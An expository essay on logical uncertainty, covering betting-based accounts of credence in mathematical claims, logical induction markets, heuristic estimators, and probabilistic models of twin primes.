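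The standard theory of credence has the same difficulty. Let A be the definition of π together with the ordinary principles of arithmetic. If E is true, it follows from A, so A cannot hold while E fails. The rules of probability then require a credence in E at least as high as the credence in A. Anyone certain of A must therefore be certain of E if E is true and, by the same argument, certain that E is false if it is false, so a credence of 0.5 breaks the rules either way. Philosophers call the requirement that every theorem have probability 1 "logical omniscience". It forbids doubt about what follows from things one already knows, which they call "logical uncertainty".

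The betting argument leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the digit is 7. Someone who pays 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if E is true will then lose 50 cents in every possible world. Under the theory, such a guaranteed loss is a sign of irrationality, even if neither the buyer nor the seller can tell that it is guaranteed.

Leonard Savage, one of the theory's main founders, acknowledged this problem in *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967). He gave the example of a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking. He suspected that any attempt would lead to a paradox, but he could not prove it.

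StorageReview's record computation of π used 13.7 kilowatt-hours of electricity per trillion digits. At that rate, a quadrillion digits would need 13,700 kilowatt-hours, which costs $1,644 at 12 cents each. Suppose a ticket on "even" or "odd" costs half its prize. The expected profit is zero for a buyer who doesn't know the digit and half the prize for one who does. The computation therefore pays for itself only if the prize is above $3,288, even if the machine is free to use. The theory requires this computation even for a one-dollar ticket, which is absurdly more work than the bet justifies.

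### Rules for people who have not done the derivation

Ian Hacking replied to Savage in the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*. He argued that the theory should replace logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. A person can know P and know that P implies Q, yet not know Q because they have never put the two together. On Hacking's view, they need not be certain of Q, because the rules apply only to the logical relations they have recognised. Someone who knows that no digit is both even and odd must still make their credences in "even" and "odd" add up to 1, but neither has to be 0.

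The main objection to Hacking's standard is that it is too lenient on people who have thought very little. Somebody who never noticed that "even" and "odd" exclude each other could have a credence of 0.9 that the digit is even and 0.9 that it is odd without breaking any rule. The standard explains why Savage's bettor is blameless, but it also makes people blameless when they could have noticed their mistake in a second.

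Jaakko Hintikka met the same problem in the logic of knowledge. In his theory, a person knows whatever is true in every world that is possible as far as they know. If all of these worlds obey logic, the person knows every theorem. In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), Hintikka admitted logically impossible worlds, as long as the person could not reason far enough to find the contradiction. He used a construction by Veikko Rantala, which treats checking a statement such as "every number has a larger one" as a series of draws from an urn. In Rantala's worlds, unlike in ordinary ones, the urn's contents can change between draws, and a person who thinks only a few draws ahead may not notice.

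Richard Pettigrew combines this idea with credences in *Logical Ignorance and Logical Learning* (2021), which builds on Hacking. On his account, a person's credences should be a weighted average over the cases the person has not ruled out. For the quadrillionth digit there are ten cases, one for each value. Nine are impossible, but nobody knows which nine. Equal weights give 0.1 to each digit and 0.5 to E. Credences of 0.5 in "even" and 0.6 in "odd" are not an average of the ten, and they would lead to a loss in every case. Learning a logical fact removes some of the cases. Pettigrew also discusses when it is irrational not to have ruled out a case, which partly answers the complaint about lazy thinkers. He still requires full omniscience of ideal reasoners with unlimited time and memory.

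The worlds don't determine the weights, however. If the quadrillionth digit is really a 7, a world where it is a 4 must contain an arithmetic error, which could be in any of an enormous number of steps. Counting such worlds by where the error occurs might give some digits more worlds than others. The equal weights come from treating the ten digits alike, which people have to justify in another way, for example from the known digits.

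### Probabilities that change by thought alone

A probability of this sort should change as a person thinks, even without new empirical evidence. The statistician I. J. Good called such probabilities dynamic. One of his main examples was chess, where the rules and the position determine the result of perfect play, but a player's estimate of that result changes as they analyze further.

A smaller example is the claim that 7²²² ends in 9. At first sight the probability might be 1/10. But a power of 7 cannot be even or a multiple of 5, so the last digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, which suggests 1/4. An even power is a square, and odd squares that are not multiples of 5 end in 1 or 9, which suggests 1/2. The last digits of the powers of 7 run 7, 9, 3, 1 and then repeat. Since 222 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, the last digit is 9, and reasoning alone has raised the probability from 1/10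 to 1.

This accurately describes what people do, but not what the next number should be. The usual rule for learning is a rule for revising credences when new evidence arrives, and it applies only to someone who has already done all the logic. Good also recommended that people consider the time and effort of thinking when they decide how long to continue. But making that decision takes time and effort too, and one can see why Savage suspected a paradox.

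Haim Gaifman gave the idea a more exact form in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). He ties probabilities to a limited stock of sentences and to the deductions that a reasoner can make about them with the resources available. The ordinary rules of probability hold in full within that stock. For the digit of π, the stock could be the ten sentences "the digit is 0", "the digit is 1" and so on, plus everything that can be built from them with "and", "or" and "not". That makes 1,024 distinct claims, few enough for a person to keep their probabilities consistent easily. A theorem outside the stock doesn't make those probabilities inconsistent.

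But the probabilities then depend on which sentences are in the stock. For 7²²², a reasoner with only the ten sentences about the last digit would give each digit a probability of 1/10. One whose stock also includes the facts about even numbers and multiples of 5 would give 1, 3, 7 and 9 a probability of 1/4 each. Gaifman accepts that such probabilities shift with context. A critic can reply that this leaves the hard question unanswered, because someone still has to say which deductions a reasonable person should have made before betting.

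Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane reject this approach in *What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?* (2012). They keep the strict rules, so that anyone with a credence of 0.5 in E is incoherent, and they measure how incoherent the person is. Roughly, the measure is the largest sure loss that somebody could impose on the person, divided by the amount at stake. A credence of 0.5 in E allows a sure loss of 50 cents on a one-dollar ticket. On this view, uncertainty about mathematics, unlike doubt about a coin, falls short of standards that the person already accepts.

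This keeps the theory simple and allows for more and less serious failures. Its weakness as a guide for bettors is that the size of the failure depends on the unknown digit. If the digit is even, a person who gave E a credence of 0.99 on a whim is far less incoherent than one who carefully gave it 0.5. Nobody can tell which of the two did better until the computation is finished, and even then most people would call the second more reasonable.

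### A bet before and after the computation

In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) defines a subjective probability as the best guess that "a smart but still computationally bounded gambler" would make about an empirical or logical fact. The gambler might give a party a 52% chance of winning the next election and the trillionth digit of π a 50% chance of being even, and see no correlation between the two.

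Mathematical claims can also be correlated. Winer's example is P ≠ NP and EXP ≠ NEXP, two statements about which problems computers can solve in a reasonable time. EXP ≠ NEXP is known to imply P ≠ NP. A gambler who knows this but is sure of neither statement should therefore become more confident that P ≠ NP on learning that EXP ≠ NEXP, even though each statement is either true in every possible world or false in every one.

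The definition doesn't specify how smart the gambler is or how much computation the gambler can do. Access to other people's results matters too. Peter Trueb computed 22.4 trillion digits in 2016, including the trillionth, so a gambler who can download the file should not say 50%. The definition also doesn't include a method for arriving at the guess, though logical induction, a theory based on a betting market, is one attempt to supply one. But under the definition, the probability belongs to a reasoner with particular abilities and resources, who has a reason to get it right.

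Suppose Nora, who has no way to compute the quadrillionth digit, trades tickets that pay one dollar if E is true. Her fair price is 50 cents. Then Lin computes the digit in secret. Nora's evidence and price don't change, but she would be unwise to trade with Lin, because an offer from Lin of 60 cents for a ticket would be a good reason to think that the digit is even.

Now Lin publishes the printout, which shows a 4. With the error rate assumed earlier, 1 run in 1,000, Nora's fair price rises to about 99.94 cents. It stays below a dollar because the machine may have failed. If a second machine with the same error rate, using an independent method, also prints a 4, the probability that the digit is something else falls to about one in nine million. The nomic probability under the full description has not changed throughout, and it is 1 if the printouts are right.

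Calculations like Nora's are routine for anyone who uses a computer to answer a mathematical question, but the strict theory doesn't allow for them. To get 99.94 cents, she has to consider the case in which the digit is a 7 and the machine printed a 4 by mistake. If the digit is a 4, that case is logically impossible, and the strict theory gives it probability 0 from the start. Nora needs something like Hacking's or Pettigrew's possibilities even to describe what she learned from the printout.

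A policy of pricing such tickets at 50 cents can be tested, although the 4 does not show that 50 cents was a bad price beforehand. In June 2024 the π record stood at 202 trillion digits. Anyone could then have set a price of 50 cents for "even" on each of the next 112 trillion digits, all of which StorageReview had computed by November 2025. Razeto and Rossi's tests found no bias in any part of the expansion, so about half of those tickets would have paid out, and a trader who paid 60 cents for each would have lost about ten cents per ticket on average.

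## A betting market on the outputs of slow programs: logical induction

Winer's definition of subjective probability leaves open how smart the gambler is, and Hacking's standard gives people no probability for a theorem before they recognise its proof. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) addresses both gaps with a single requirement. It keeps the traditional idea that nobody should be able to exploit a reasoner's credences by betting, but limits the bettors' computing power.

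The new requirement, unlike the strict theory, allows a few guaranteed losses. The reasoner fails only if some fast program could keep making money from the reasoner's prices forever while never risking more than a fixed sum.

### The prover, the prices and the traders

The market covers every sentence of a formal language, including ones such as "this program outputs 0 on input 7". A theorem prover publishes a growing list of sentences it has proved. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every sentence that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers. The obvious proof of what a program outputs is a record of its whole run, so a claim about a slow program may not appear on the list for a very long time.

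Each day the market sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence. Like the tickets in the earlier bets, a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so we can read its price as a credence.

A trader is a program that takes the day number n and produces a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. A program that needs 2ⁿ steps on day n is too slow. Traders can do more work each day than the day before, but they fall further behind computations whose length grows exponentially.

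The number of shares a trader buys must also vary continuously with the prices, because some sentences are about the market itself. For example, the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" is true and worth buying at 49 cents, but false and worth selling at 50 cents. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would trade at every price. If its purchases instead shrink smoothly to zero and then turn into sales, there is always a price at which it doesn't trade.

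### What counts as beating the market

Traders hold many shares in sentences the prover has not settled, so the value of their holdings is uncertain. Garrabrant and colleagues consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the prover's list so far, checking only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Each labelling gives a possible value for a trader's cash and shares. A trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

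Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves the sentence on day 10, the trader has risked at most five dollars. From then on, the trader gains 50 cents every day, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose the prover has proved "A or B" but will never prove either one, and shares of A cost 20 cents while shares of B cost 30. Ten shares of each cost five dollars together and are worth at least ten dollars on every remaining labelling. A trader that repeats this purchase exploits the market without learning which sentence is true.

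To exploit a market that prices every bet on "even" at 50 cents, a trader would have to keep picking digits of π on which it does better than chance, using only an efficient program. Winning a single bet does not count as exploitation.

### How the algorithm sets the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors exist by giving a three-stage algorithm that builds one for any theorem prover.

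A budgeting routine scales down a trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than a set amount. A second routine merges all efficient traders into one "trading firm". No program can recognise every efficient program in advance, so the routine runs each candidate under a time limit and cancels its trade for the day if it doesn't finish in time. The kth trader joins on day k, and each trader's trades get half the weight of the previous trader's. The firm's total losses therefore stay below a fixed amount, and if any single trader can exploit the market, the firm can too.

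The last routine sets the day's prices so that the firm can gain almost nothing. Because the firm's trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at some prices it makes no trades, except perhaps to buy at a full dollar or sell at zero, which cannot earn anything. The routine searches by brute force for fractions close enough to those prices that the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. Gains of at most 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than a dollar, so the firm cannot exploit the market, and neither can any efficient trader.

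### Five days of trading

Five traders are enough to show how the market works. Let "Slow" be a program that outputs 0 or 1 on every whole number, and suppose the traders bet on whether it outputs 1 on input 8. The prover will finish that run on day 5. In the rules below, a negative number of shares is a sale.

- Base Rate buys 10 × (0.30 − price) shares of "outputs 1", because Slow has output 1 on 30% of the inputs settled so far.
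- Even Split buys 10 × (0.50 − price) shares of "outputs 0".
- Balancer buys 45 × (1 − the sum of the two prices) shares of each sentence.
- Pattern buys 10 × (0.70 − price) shares of "outputs 1", because Slow has output 1 on 70% of the settled multiples of 4.
- Proof Reader buys five shares of anything the prover has established and sells five of anything it has refuted, at any price.

| Day | What changes | Price of "outputs 1" | Price of "outputs 0" |
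|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Base Rate and Even Split trade | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Balancer joins | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 3 | Pattern joins | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Losses on other inputs cut Base Rate to a quarter of its size and bankrupt Even Split | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 5 | The run ends with output 1, and Proof Reader joins | 1 | 0 |

On day 2 Balancer buys 0.9 shares of each sentence for about 88 cents. Together the shares will be worth 90 cents whatever Slow outputs, so Balancer makes money knowing only that Slow outputs 0 or 1. Its purchases push the sum of the prices from 0.80 to 0.98. On day 3 Base Rate sells two shares to Pattern at 50 cents. On day 4 the price of "outputs 1" is an average of 0.30 and 0.70, with four times as much weight on Pattern's figure.

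On day 5 the price reaches its ceiling of one dollar. At that price, Base Rate and Pattern together sell 4.75 shares, while Proof Reader buys five. The market supplies the remaining quarter of a share for 25 cents, which is what it is worth.

The day 4 price of 0.62 is a compromise between two frequencies, weighted by how well bets based on each have done. It is not itself the frequency of 1s in any class of inputs. In a real logical inductor, new traders keep arriving. If the rate of 1s among the multiples of 4 stays at 70%, and no efficient program can find a further pattern among them, the prices for later multiples of 4 will approach 0.70.

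### What the prices learn

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many theorems from the requirement alone, so the theorems hold for every logical inductor, however it is built. They usually prove a theorem by describing a trader that would exploit the market if the theorem failed.

For example, the price of each sentence converges to a limit. If a price kept swinging from below 40 cents to above 60, a trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at each high, gaining at least 20 cents each time. The limiting prices also obey all the rules of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction, so they meet the strict standard that no real reasoner can meet. For a sentence about a program's output on one input, the limit is always 0 or 1, so only the earlier prices can reflect uncertainty.

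Those earlier prices can be accurate long before the prover finds the proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. The prover has to run it on each input separately, which takes one day for the first input, ten for the second, a hundred for the third and so on. The proof for input 20 will arrive after 10¹⁹ days. The price on day n of "it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" still tends to 1, because otherwise a trader could profit by repeatedly buying these shares and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who had checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the rest. The sum of the separate prices for 0, 1 and 2 on day n also tends to 1, for the same reason that Balancer made money.

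Some sequences have no pattern that an efficient trader can use. An example is the digits of π at positions that grow too fast for anyone to compute the digits in time. Suppose a tenth of these digits are 7s, and no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion. Then the price on day n of a share that pays $1 if the nth of these digits is a 7 tends to 10 cents. If the price stayed at 8 cents, a trader that bought every share would gain an average of two cents per share. The limiting price matches the probability of 0.1 that most people would give to a 7, and it applies to each digit before the prover settles it. The assumption that no efficient rule can find such a subsequence is unproved, as is the normality of π.

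The theorems apply even when there is no stable frequency. Suppose the sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every sentence in a block is true if the block's own remote digit of π is even and false if it is odd. Each block makes up more than 90% of all the sentences up to its end, so the share of true sentences at that point is either above 90% or below 10%, and it never settles. The price still tends to 0.5, provided no efficient trader that spreads its bets over many blocks can do better. A theory that defines probability as a limiting frequency would give these sentences no probability.

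Prices also do not drift in a predictable direction. On day n, the price of the nth sentence is close to the market's expected value for its price on a given later day. This partly answers the question, raised by Good's dynamic probabilities, of how a person's probability should change with further thought. It may change a great deal, but the reasoner should not be able to predict the average direction of the change.

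### The first digit of an enormous number

A year earlier, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) proposed a narrower standard, a test for methods that quickly assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. The test uses the sequence 3↑ⁿ3, in which one arrow means raising to a power and each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. The first term is 3³, or 27. The second is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of powers of 3 with 7,625,597,484,987 levels, and we will probably never know its first digit.

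Every term is a power of 3, and powers of 3 follow Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit occurs in many natural collections of numbers. A number starts with 1 if it lies between 1 and 2 times a power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, that range covers log₁₀(2), or about 0.301, of the distance from one power of ten to the next. The powers of 3 spread evenly over this scale, so about 30.1% of them start with 1. Six of the first 20 do, beginning with 19,683.

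A method passes the Benford test if the probability it assigns to the nth term starting with 1 tends to 0.301 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as the only reasonable answer for someone who cannot compute the digit, even though each term either starts with 1 or doesn't. Their view depends on the conjecture that 1s are as common in this sequence as in the powers of 3 overall, and that the sequence has no pattern that would allow better predictions. The proof of Benford's law covers the powers of 3 taken in order, but this sequence includes very few of them.

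A program could pass by having 0.301 written into it. The generalized test therefore asks for the right limit on every sequence of sentences that looks like the tosses of a biased coin. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p. Every sentence in it must be provable or refutable, and a program must be able to recognise its members within a time limit. Then let W be any program that selects some of the sentences within the same limit. If r is the share of provable sentences among the first m that W selects, then

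|r − p| < c × k(W) × √(log log m) / √m

Here k(W) is the length of W in bits, and c is a constant that is the same for every W and every m from 3 upwards. The permitted gap between r and p shrinks as the sample grows, and is about 76 times smaller for a million sentences than for a hundred. The gap can be larger for longer selection programs, because someone who tries enough complicated rules will find one that picks a skewed sample by luck. The formula comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which describes how far the share of heads strays from p in a long series of real coin tosses. A truly random sequence satisfies the condition with probability 1.

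The algorithm that passes this test is in effect a procedure for choosing reference classes. To give sentence number N a probability, it runs through all short programs that accept N, each of which defines a class containing the sentence. It then picks the probability that best meets the following condition. For any class, there should be a simple class whose overlap with it has a share of proved sentences close to that probability, allowing for the size of the sample. A class that contains only sentence N has no settled members, so it cannot force the probability to 0 or 1 the way the narrowest class did for the engineer's photograph.

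In 2015 Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether a method could pass the test and also give all sentences probabilities that converge and are consistent with one another. Logical inductors do both, though their theorem uses a somewhat different definition of a patternless sequence.

### Von Mises with a deadline

Both definitions closely resemble an idea of Richard von Mises. He defined probabilities as limiting frequencies in sequences where no gambler could gain by choosing when to bet. The share of heads among the tosses the gambler bets on has to stay the same whether he bets on every third toss, only after three tails in a row, or by any other rule that doesn't use the result of the toss he is betting on. Critics objected that some mathematical rule will always happen to pick out exactly the heads. In 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed to fix this by admitting only the rules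 that a computer could follow.

Church's version still excludes every sequence that a deterministic program produces. A computer can follow the rule "bet on a digit of π if it is even" by computing the digit first, so the bettor wins every time. The definition of an irreducible pattern avoids this by giving the selecting program a time limit. A sequence can therefore look random to anyone who must bet by a certain day, even though anyone with enough time could compute every term.

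Von Mises required only that the frequency approach the right limit, whereas the 2015 definition also constrains how fast it does so. The definition in *Logical Induction* again concerns only the limit, but it allows rules that depend on the market's prices, so the same sequence might be patternless relative to one market and not to another.

Von Mises also refused to give probabilities to single cases. A logical inductor does price every sentence, but the requirement doesn't restrict any individual price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing all of a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor. The market could price every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 2", at zero on day 23, as long as it recovered afterwards. If the engineer's 0.3 for one photograph is a price on one day, 0.9 would satisfy the requirement equally well.

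A defender can reply that the same is true of any long-run standard, and that one foolish premium doesn't show that an insurer's methods are bad. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but judging whether 0.3 is right for this photograph today requires looking at the particular market that produced it, including the order in which its traders joined. Two logical inductors with different lists of traders can give different probabilities for the photograph until the prover determines the answer.

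### Waiting times and open questions

These results describe what happens eventually, and in general nobody can compute how long that takes. If a program could compute how soon the price of any theorem gets within a given distance of a dollar, then a program could also decide whether any given sentence is a theorem. Church and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can decide this.

The price of a general claim may never approach a dollar, even when the prices of its individual cases do. This happens with the program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2. The prover never establishes the claim about all inputs, and the price of an unprovable sentence always has a limit below a dollar. Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can become certain of every generalisation whose cases all hold while also keeping an open mind about unproved sentences and meeting a weak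 form of coherence. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) is a study of the limits of computable inductive logics.

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm is not for practical use. They compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s. Nobody can run that theory in full, but its basic idea of rewarding accurate experts and penalising complicated ones is now common in statistics. Users also can't direct the algorithm to work on one particular sentence, such as a conjecture that someone urgently needs to bet on, so Savage's question about the effort of thinking remains open.

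The idea has nevertheless been used as a model. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, applies it to programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a fixed search limit, that the other program will cooperate. If it finds no proof, it treats an opponent that is nearly certain to cooperate the same as one that is sure to defect. Logical induction would give FairBot a price for "the opponent cooperates", which it could revise as the proof search continued.

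*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related standard to language models by treating a model's probability of answering "yes" to a question as a price. A trader can make a guaranteed profit if the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" don't add up to 1, or if it gives different probabilities to two wordings of the same question. The paper measures the largest guaranteed profit, as Seidenfeld and his colleagues do for people, but it also defines versions that allow only limited classes of traders. Unlike the full requirement, this test can be run on existing models. It only checks whether prices for a finite set of propositions are consistent, so a model could pass with prices that are consistent but wrong.

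### Trust by track record

Another objection would apply even if the algorithm were fast. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) point out that a logical inductor would not automatically respond to a good heuristic argument, one that derives a best guess from the structure of a problem without proving it. The inductor would learn to rely on such arguments only after they had predicted well.

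This learning could take a very long time. Suppose somebody discovers a convincing argument that Slow outputs 1 on 90% of large inputs. A mathematician who understood the argument would change her estimate right away. But if the first trader to bet on such arguments is number 1,000 on the list, its starting weight is 2⁹⁹⁹ times smaller than that of trader number 1 with the same budget. Even if it doubled its money with every bet, it would need about a thousand wins in a row to reach trader number 1's starting weight.

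One could reply that mathematicians also learned to trust such arguments from experience. The mathematician who changes her mind in an afternoon has spent years seeing which kinds of reasoning hold up, and a logical inductor that had run for long enough would have the same advantage. Christiano and colleagues accept much of this. They describe themselves as reasoners in that position, who have noticed that heuristic arguments often predict well and now want to know what makes one valid. They likewise argue that a neural network trained to judge mathematical statements might become very good at weighing heuristic arguments, but a description of its training would not explain how it weighed them.

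*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) makes a similar distinction. A logical inductor reasons inductively, because it gives more weight to the algorithms that have done well so far, whereas the paper's goal is deductive reasoning about the quantity itself. The two approaches could well produce the same number. If both gave 0.9 for Slow's next large input, the logical inductor's figure would be based on the past success of certain traders, and the heuristic estimate on how Slow works.

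## Twin primes: random models of a fixed sequence

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13 or 17 and 19. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many of them. In September 2026, the statistician Weijie Su said in an interview with 韩 that a proof was still far off (*孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读*, 2026).

A short program can list the twin primes, and the list could not have been different. Number theorists nevertheless say that a number near a million has about a 1 in 14 chance of being prime, and they can use such probabilities to predict the number of twin primes below a million to within 1%. These predictions are heuristic estimates.

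### From one prime to a pair

The argument starts from the prime number theorem, which Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved in 1896. About N/ln N of the whole numbers up to N are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. A number picked at random from that range is therefore prime with probability about 1/ln N. This probability is an ordinary relative frequency. For N = 1,000,000, the estimate is about 0.072.

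The same holds for x + 2, but it is extremely hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime. Christiano and colleagues recommend a default for such cases, the presumption of independence. Under this default, someone who has probabilities for two events, and knows nothing about how the events are related, should multiply the probabilities to estimate the chance that both occur. The probability that both numbers are prime is then 1/ln²N, and there should be about N/ln²N pairs. This gives 5,239 pairs below a million, while the true count is 8,169.

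A default is open to revision, and here there is an obvious reason to revise it. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd as well, and odd numbers are twice as likely to be prime as numbers in general. This doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it. A random number escapes being a multiple of 3 with probability 2/3, so under independence x and x + 2 would both escape with probability 4/9. In fact both escape only when x leaves a remainder of 2, which has probability 1/3, or three quarters of 4/9. For any odd prime p, the correction is to multiply by

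(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)²

This is 0.9375 for p = 5 and 0.972 for p = 7, and it approaches 1 as p grows. The product over all odd primes is the twin prime constant C₂, about 0.660. With the doubling, the whole correction is 2C₂, or about 1.32.

The density 1/ln N is right for numbers near N, but primes are more common among smaller numbers, and the difference matters at this size. Integrating 1/ln²x from 2 to N accounts for it.

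| What the estimate takes into account | Pairs below 1,000,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond independence | 5,239 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 10,478 |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 7,859 |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 7,368 |
| Divisibility by every prime (2C₂N/ln²N) | 6,917 |
| The same, with primes more common among small numbers | 8,248 |
| Actual count | 8,169 |

Every step in the table is sound, but the estimates don't approach the truth steadily. Allowing for 2 and 3 happens to bring the estimate within 4% of the count, and adjusting for the remaining primes then makes it 15% too low. Christiano and colleagues think no reasonable method can avoid this. They consider the sum of three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1. A sensible first guess is 0. A proof that the first number is +1 raises the guess to 1, but if the other two are −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has made the guess worse.

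### A random set in place of the primes

In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér turned this style of reasoning into a model. In his model, each whole number x from 3 upwards belongs to a random set with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others. Anything very likely to be true of this set is a plausible conjecture about the primes. For example, the set contains infinitely many pairs (x, x + 2) with probability 1.

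About half the members of Cramér's set are even, so the model omits the factor of 2 that comes from parity. In a 2012 blog post, Terence Tao stated two rules that cover the model and its correction. His "basic heuristic" is to expect events to behave as if they were independent when there is no obvious reason for a strong correlation. When there is an obvious correlation but nobody suspects any others, his "advanced heuristic" is to expect the events to behave as if they were independent once we hold fixed whatever causes that correlation. For twin primes, the first cause is parity. Half of all numbers x are odd, and for those, x and x + 2 are each prime with probability 2/ln N. The estimate becomes 1/2 × 2/ln N × 2/ln N, or 2/ln²N. Treating 3, 5, 7 and the other odd primes the same way gives the remaining factor, C₂.

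Christiano and colleagues sampled Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of the conjectures. Cramér's model alone was enough for about 30%. They warn against taking these figures too seriously, since they were judging their own arguments. A test on a problem whose answer is now known is better evidence. In 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam replaced the perfect powers in Fermat's last theorem with random sets of similar density, and showed that the corresponding statement would almost surely be true. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem more than twenty years later.

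### Consecutive primes

The same argument fails for pairs (x, x + 1). If "x is prime" and "x + 1 is prime" were independent, there would again be about 5,239 pairs below a million and, with probability 1, infinitely many in total. In fact there is only one pair, 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even and 2 is the only even prime.

Christiano and colleagues use this example to separate two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance variation between random sets. Under the corrected model, we expect about 1.6 twin prime pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, with about a 21% chance of none and a 7% chance of at least four. There are four, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091, which is a little surprising but no reason to doubt the model. Below a million, the typical chance variation is about √8,248, or 91 pairs, so an error of 79 is unremarkable.

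The other kind is the risk that the model has left out a relation between the events, which Christiano and colleagues call defeasibility. The probability of 1 for infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1 meant only that almost every random set in the model contains infinitely many such pairs. It did not allow for a mistake in the model, so discovering that the claim is false shows that the model was the wrong one to use, not that a very improbable event happened.

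Some failures of the method are harder to spot than overlooking the difference between odd and even numbers. Suppose we want to estimate the density of primes near a million. A number is prime if no smaller prime divides it, and a prime p divides a random number with probability 1/p. Multiplying 1 − 1/p over all primes below a million gives 0.041. But every composite number below a million has a prime factor below 1,000, so it seems just as valid to multiply over only those primes, which gives 0.081. The true density is 0.072. Presuming independence gives either wrong answer, depending on which primes we include. The divisibility events are in fact related. For instance, no number below a million is a multiple of two different primes above 1,000.

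Cramér's model also contained a subtler mistake. It concerns the stretch of numbers just after x with length (ln x)³. In the model, with probability 1, the percentage difference between the share of primes in that stretch and 1/ln x shrinks to zero as x grows. In 1985, about half a century after Cramér's paper, Helmut Maier proved that, however far out one goes, there are stretches where the actual count of primes differs from the model's prediction by at least a fixed percentage. The cause is again divisibility by small primes, which specialists had long known about without seeing that it mattered here.

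### A program that weighs arguments

In all these examples, people had to judge which relations mattered. Christiano and colleagues ask whether a program could make that judgment. A proof checker takes a formal statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator would take a formal expression Y and a set of arguments Π, and return a best guess G(Y | Π). It would always give a number, even with no arguments. It would not search for arguments itself, so its guesses could only be as good as the arguments people gave it. To get the probability of a statement, one would let Y be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

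They ask for six properties:

- The guess for a constant is that constant.
- The guess for aX + bY is a times the guess for X plus b times the guess for Y.
- For a proof that X is at least 0, there is a matching argument that keeps the guess for X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments are present.
- An irrelevant argument changes nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
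- If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the guess for XY is the guess for X times the guess for Y.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. One simple estimator that fails always guesses the midpoint between the highest and lowest values that anyone has proved possible. Suppose A and B are two complicated quantities, each either 0 or 1, about which nobody can prove anything more. Exactly one of the four possible combinations occurs, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The midpoint rule gives each combination a probability of 1/2, for a total of 2. A reasonable estimator would give each 1/4.

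*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* adds a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Take the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, a sensible guess is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit in the sum is a 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits lead to the true value, 78. Before the estimator gets the first proof, its best guess about its own next guess should still be 90, much as prices in a logical inductor don't drift in a predictable direction. In symbols, if Π′ is a part of Π,

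G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

A program might satisfy this equation merely by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | Π) and treating them as a special case. The equation also gives little help with simple expressions, because it only concerns the estimator's guesses about itself.

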